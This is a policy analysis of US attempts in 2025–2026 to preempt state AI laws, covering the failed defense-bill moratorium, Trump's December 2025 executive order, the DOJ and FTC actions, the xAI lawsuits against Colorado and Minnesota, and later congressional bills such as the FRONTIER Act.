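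The lack of federal rules to replace the state ones explains more of the opposition. *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, argued that Scalise and Cruz had twice pushed preemption "without a meaningful federal standard" and had united child-safety groups, Bannon's followers, AI safety advocates and the left against them. The article said the two men were probably willing to bargain but had opened with a demand that hardened the opposition. It concluded that preemption without such a standard was now "dead in the water".

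Several opponents' later actions support this view. Lori Trahan signed Matsui's letter, which complained of the lack of federal protections, and seven months later released the compromise draft with Obernolte. Blackburn had abandoned the summer compromise, saying Congress first had to pass laws such as the Kids Online Safety Act. By June 2026 she was discussing some preemption in exchange for White House support for that act, age verification and the NO FAKES Act. The slow progress of those talks suggests that a federal standard is necessary for a deal but may not be enough. Child-safety groups, for instance, were still uncomfortable with overriding state laws.

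Transformer is less certain about what Scalise and Cruz offered in November. Some unpublished drafts reportedly included narrow federal standards. Members who heard "moratorium" and remembered the one proposed that summer may have rejected something broader than the leaders intended. Hawley, for example, said that no state regulation touching AI could remain in force under the provision.

The 99–1 vote in the summer was a poor guide to how many senators would accept preemption. In *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, written for the Center for American Progress, Alvarez (2025) argued that the moratorium failed because Cruz's team had reshaped it awkwardly to satisfy the budget rules and drafted it badly, not because almost every senator opposed a ban on state AI laws. Without the House's exemption for criminal laws, for example, the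 Senate version might have blocked Utah from enforcing its law against AI-generated child sexual abuse material. This account is more credible because Alvarez opposed preemption and had reason to present the vote as a decisive rejection. It also helps explain why Scalise and Cruz thought a second attempt was worth making.

### How much did public pressure matter?

Americans for Responsible Innovation credited the public campaign, which it had helped to run. MacKenzie's *AI Law Preemption Dropped from NDAA* quotes the group's president, Brad Carson, as saying that the attempt had "activated a movement that clapped back" and that Congress had "gotten the message". The dates only partly support this claim. Reed and Rogers had both declared their opposition by the end of the first week. The letters from state lawmakers, attorneys general and whistleblowers all came later, the last of them on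 the day Scalise conceded. The letters may have kept wavering members from supporting the provision, but they did not create the resistance on the Armed Services committees.

Earlier campaigning probably had more influence. Markey and Warren reminded their colleagues of the governors, attorneys general and state lawmakers who had opposed the summer moratorium, so members knew from the start to expect opposition at home. DeSantis and Sanders also spoke out in the first days, when Republican members were deciding what they thought.

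### The executive order as a fallback

Losing this fight mattered less to Trump because he had another plan. Semafor reported on 19 November that the White House was considering an executive order if the moratorium did not pass in the defense bill. Republican leaders reportedly asked him to hold the order back while they negotiated, which suggests they saw it as a threat to the talks at that stage. Once the talks had failed, he could announce it. At the time of the concession, however, nobody involved said publicly that the order was a reason for giving up, and Scalise said he was still looking for another bill to carry the moratorium.

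Trump's conduct is better evidence that having an executive order as a fallback mattered. A reported White House veto threat led congressional leaders to remove two provisions that Democrats wanted, on Confederate base names and collective bargaining for civilian defense workers. No comparable threat over AI became public. On 9 December, two days after the bill's text came out without preemption, the White House said Trump intended to sign it. On the morning of 8 December, he had already promised "a ONE RULE Executive Order this week" in a post quoted by StateScoop's *State AI law moratorium omitted from 2026 defense bill*.

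## What did the executive order do in its place?

In an order signed on 11 December 2025, Trump directed federal lawyers to sue over state AI laws, threatened to withhold federal money from states and started work on national rules. The order could not cancel any state law. By December 2026 the clearest change had come in Colorado, which agreed to hold off enforcing its AI law and then replaced it. Other states kept passing new AI laws.

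### From the leaked draft to the signed order

The White House had a draft of the executive order by 19 November, two days after Scalise revealed the plan for the defense bill. The Information, Reuters and Semafor reported on the draft, and Shakeel Hashim then published the full text in Transformer. Trump held the order back during the defense-bill talks and signed it on 11 December, three days after his "ONE RULE" post.

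The signed order kept the draft's main measures but dropped its attack on California. In the draft, the White House had called SB 53, the state's transparency law for frontier developers, "complex and burdensome" and said it was based on a "purely speculative suspicion" of catastrophic risk. It had also blamed such laws on "sophisticated proponents of a fear-based regulatory capture strategy", meaning people who stir up fear of AI to win rules that suit them. The final text, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), omits both passages. The only state it names is Colorado. Trump claimed that the state's ban on algorithmic discrimination might force AI models to produce false results.

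Even after the change, California's SB 53 remained an obvious target because it is mostly about disclosure and reporting. The final order still required the Commerce Department to identify state laws that may unconstitutionally compel AI companies to disclose or report information, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to consider a national disclosure standard that would preempt conflicting state laws.

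Section 8 of the signed order contains exceptions that Hashim's summary of the draft does not mention. Trump told his advisers to write a legislative recommendation for preempting state AI laws, but not to propose overriding otherwise lawful state laws on child safety, on data centers and computing infrastructure, or on a state government's own purchase and use of AI. The advisers could exempt other topics too. The first two exceptions correspond to complaints that DeSantis and Sanders had made in November. The exceptions limit only what the White House may recommend to Congress, so they do not prevent the Justice Department from suing over a child-safety law or the Commerce Department from listing one as "onerous".

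### Why an order cannot override a state law

State law must give way to the Constitution and to federal law, including regulations that agencies issue under powers Congress has given them. An executive order is an instruction to federal officials, and it does not bind a state legislature without authority from Congress or the Constitution. Four days after the signing, Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), wrote that "the president does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws", as quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Trump's order presents its measures as a stopgap until a national standard exists, and requires officials to carry them out "consistent with applicable law".

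Each part of the order therefore depends on somebody else's power.

| Instrument | Deadline | What it needs to affect a state law |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department task force that sues states | 10 January 2026 | A court ruling against the law, or a state that gives in |
| Commerce Department list of "onerous" state laws | 11 March 2026 | No legal force of its own; it supplies targets for lawsuits and funding penalties |
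| Notice making listed states ineligible for some BEAD broadband money | 11 March 2026 | A funding condition that Congress has allowed, and a state that prefers the money to its law |
| Conditions on other discretionary grants | None | The same |
| FCC proceeding on a national disclosure standard | 90 days after Commerce publishes its list | Existing FCC authority over AI developers |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) policy statement | 11 March 2026 | A court that accepts the FTC's reading of its own law |
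| Legislative recommendation | None | An act of Congress |

Trump put interstate commerce first among the grounds for lawsuits. Courts have long held that the Constitution, by giving Congress power over commerce between states, also limits what states can do when Congress has not acted. States may not discriminate against out-of-state business or burden interstate trade far more than the local benefits justify. Andreessen Horowitz had promoted this argument against state AI laws in September, as Hashim noted. The argument is hard to win. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's standards for pork sold in the state, although nearly all the affected farms were elsewhere. Extra costs for companies in other states are therefore not enough alone to defeat a law. The task force could also argue that existing federal regulations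 preempt a state law, but few federal AI regulations existed to conflict with state laws.

The funding threats revived Cruz's idea from the summer. The BEAD penalty covered only "non-deployment" money, which is what remains after a state has paid to build its broadband networks. The grant conditions could go further, because Trump asked agencies to consider requiring states with AI laws to sign a binding agreement not to enforce them while the grant lasts. A state that signed would in effect accept a moratorium in exchange for money, though it could keep enforcing its law if it gave up the grant. Agencies need authority from Congress to impose such conditions, and in July 2025 the Senate rejected Cruz's attempt to write one into law. That vote does not forbid the condition, because judges interpret the laws Congress passed rather than the ones it rejected, but the administration has to find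 its authority in a broadband law written for another purpose.

### The task force and the missing list

The attorney general created the task force on 9 January 2026, a day before the deadline. The Department of Justice's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026) made the attorney general or a designee the task force's chair and drew members from the Civil Division, the Solicitor General's office and the department's senior offices. The memo repeated the legal grounds in Trump's order and named no state or law as a target.

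Commerce's list was the more important step, because other parts of the order relied on it. The department missed the 11 March deadline. It had still not released a list on 29 April, according to *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, a note by lawyers at Jenner & Block (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026). Broadband Breakfast's review of the federal campaign, published on 29 November, does not mention one, which suggests, but does not prove, that the list never appeared.

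Much of the order could not take effect without the list. Under the order, a state could lose BEAD money only after Commerce had identified its laws. The FCC's 90 days start only when the list is published, so the commission had no deadline yet. It could have chosen to begin earlier, but it would still have had to show that its powers over communications extend to AI developers. The conditions on other grants do not depend on the list, but it is unclear whether any state has lost money through them.

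### The FTC's theory of deception

The FTC, which enforces federal consumer protection law, acted almost four months late, voting 2–0 on 1 July to seek comments on a proposed policy statement. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026), the FTC would treat it as a violation of Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans deceptive business practices, for a company to distort an AI system's answers toward a hidden objective, such as an ideological one, instead of what users ask for or reasonably expect. The FTC argues that a state law requiring such distortion is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". PPC Land, a marketing news site, reported that the statement was aimed directly at Colorado's revised law.

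This theory depends on the adjustment being secret. If a company changes a hiring tool to avoid discriminatory results and tells employers so, it is hard to see who has been deceived. The company can then obey both the state and the FTC, so there is no conflict for a court to resolve. The law firm Steptoe listed how disclosures affect consumer expectations and how far implied preemption reaches among the questions the FTC had left open.

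EFF (2026) told the FTC that it cannot preempt state AI laws that Congress has not displaced, and EPIC made the same objection. EFF also argued that the proposal violates the First Amendment because the commission would decide which AI outputs are accurate enough, and that the proposed disclaimers would worsen the violation. Even a final policy statement would only announce how the FTC reads the law, and judges could disagree. Broadband Breakfast still called the statement "proposed" at the end of November.

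### The case against Colorado

The administration had more success in Colorado, where a company sued first. On 9 April 2026 Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, asked a federal court to block SB 24-205, the state's law on algorithmic discrimination, before it took effect on 30 June. xAI argued that the law compelled speech, was too vague, regulated business outside Colorado and violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. The claim about business outside Colorado was a Commerce Clause challenge, and Travis Hall had remarked in November on the absence of such challenges.

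The Justice Department joined the suit on 24 April. This was its first intervention in a case against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law*. Its complaint relied only on equal protection. The department argued first that the law compels discrimination. Companies could be liable for unintended differences in an AI system's results between groups, so the department argued that they would adjust their systems by race and sex. It also argued that the law permits discrimination, because it exempts AI systems used only to widen a pool of applicants or customers in order to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination".

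The department left out interstate commerce, the first ground in Trump's order. Procedure may partly explain this. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 gives the federal government a right to join an equal protection case that the attorney general certifies as important to the public, and the judge relied on that right when admitting the department the same day. The intervention's connection to the task force is also uncertain. National Law Review described it as the first federal move against a state AI law under Trump's order. But Cooper and colleagues pointed out that the department's press statement did not mention the task force, and the department did not answer when Axios asked.

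xAI, the department and Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, then asked the court to pause the case instead of litigating the claims. Weiser had little reason to resist, because he and Governor Polis both had reservations about the law and legislators were considering a replacement. In the joint motion, quoted by StateScoop, Weiser said he did not intend to enforce the law, or any replacement, until he had finished writing the rules to implement it.

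A magistrate judge granted the pause on 27 April. The order, reproduced in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, does more than delay enforcement. Colorado may not even investigate violations that happen before a cutoff set at 14 days after the court rules on a request by xAI for a preliminary injunction. xAI does not have to make that request until 28 days after Colorado adopts its final rules. The order also covers any replacement law passed in the same session. Cooper and colleagues described Weiser as promising not to enforce the law against xAI, but the order is not limited to xAI, so other companies appear to benefit too.

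On 14 May Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 (LawFuel, *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act*, 2026). The new law relies mainly on notices to people affected by AI decisions. EPIC complained that legislators had removed important safety and testing requirements. It also noted that many of the provisions xAI had attacked were gone, which could make some or all of xAI's claims moot. Weiser's office proposed rules on 11 August and scheduled a hearing for 26 October (Mills, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, 2026). By mid-November no one had asked the court for an injunction, and it had not ruled on whether either law was constitutional, so the ban on enforcement will very likely outlast 1 January.

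How much of this counts as a success for Trump is debatable. National Law Review attributed the replacement effort partly to pressure from the administration. But Colorado's politicians had been trying to rewrite the law long before the order, and had already postponed it. The department joined the suit only 20 days before Polis signed the new bill, when the rewrite was already under discussion. The lawsuit probably did more to stop enforcement than to change legislators' minds. It gave Weiser a formal reason to wait, and the resulting order protects companies even from the weaker law.

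### Minnesota, and new laws elsewhere

Minnesota chose to defend HF 1606, a law that bans websites and apps from letting users create realistic nude images of people with AI. The law took effect on 1 August 2026 and carries penalties of up to $500,000. xAI sued on 27 July, arguing that the law restricts free speech. On 18 August the Justice Department filed a statement in the case. The department took no position on whether the judge should block the law, but argued that it goes further than federal law and warned that heavy state rules could slow the AI industry, according to *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026).

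Hawley and other opponents of the defense-bill provision had wanted to protect laws of this kind. Even if Trump had applied the carve-outs to lawsuits, the one for child safety might not have protected all of Minnesota's law, which also covers adults.

The judge refused to block the law on 4 September. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* reports that xAI lost mainly because it had waited almost three months after the law passed before suing and had not shown irreparable harm. The judge did not consider whether the law violates the First Amendment, so the decision is of little use in predicting how similar laws will fare. xAI appealed the same day. It had also appealed an earlier decision denying it a preliminary injunction against a California law on disclosing training data.

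Six months after the order, states were increasingly regulating AI, Levy (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*. Legislators had moved from broad bills to narrower ones on matters such as chatbots for children, AI in the workplace and catastrophic risk. Levy traced this shift to governors who had vetoed or otherwise derailed earlier bills as too hard on the industry, rather than to caution in response to Trump. By October, New York and Illinois had joined California in enacting oversight of frontier models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, also reported on 1 December that state AI regulation had expanded during the year.

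### The return to Congress

The White House published its legislative recommendation on 20 March 2026, asking Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The same day, EPIC dismissed it as "light on protection". House members then wrote their own bills that offered more in return for preemption.

Obernolte and Trahan's June draft would have preempted state laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years. In return, it would have required large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks (Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). In July the two introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still apply general laws, regulate businesses that use AI, protect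 minors and set terms for their own purchases. The bill would leave most rules like Colorado's in place, although the Justice Department had concentrated on that state. Its preemption clause covers the same subjects as the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois.

By 15 October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the next defense bill, for fiscal year 2027 (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). It is unclear whether anyone has tried to attach AI preemption to it. The published versions do not settle the question because, as in 2025, leaders could raise preemption as late as the final negotiations.

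Meanwhile, the FRONTIER Act was moving toward the opponents' position. On 19 November Trahan published a summary calling for "floor preemption", under which federal law would displace weaker state laws and leave more protective ones standing. Bonta had asked for the same thing a year earlier. Developers would still have to follow the strictest state's rules, which Thierer wanted Congress to prevent. Someone would also have to decide which laws count as more protective when, for example, a state requires faster incident reports than the federal law but fewer audits. The bill's future now depends on the House, which Democrats will control from January.
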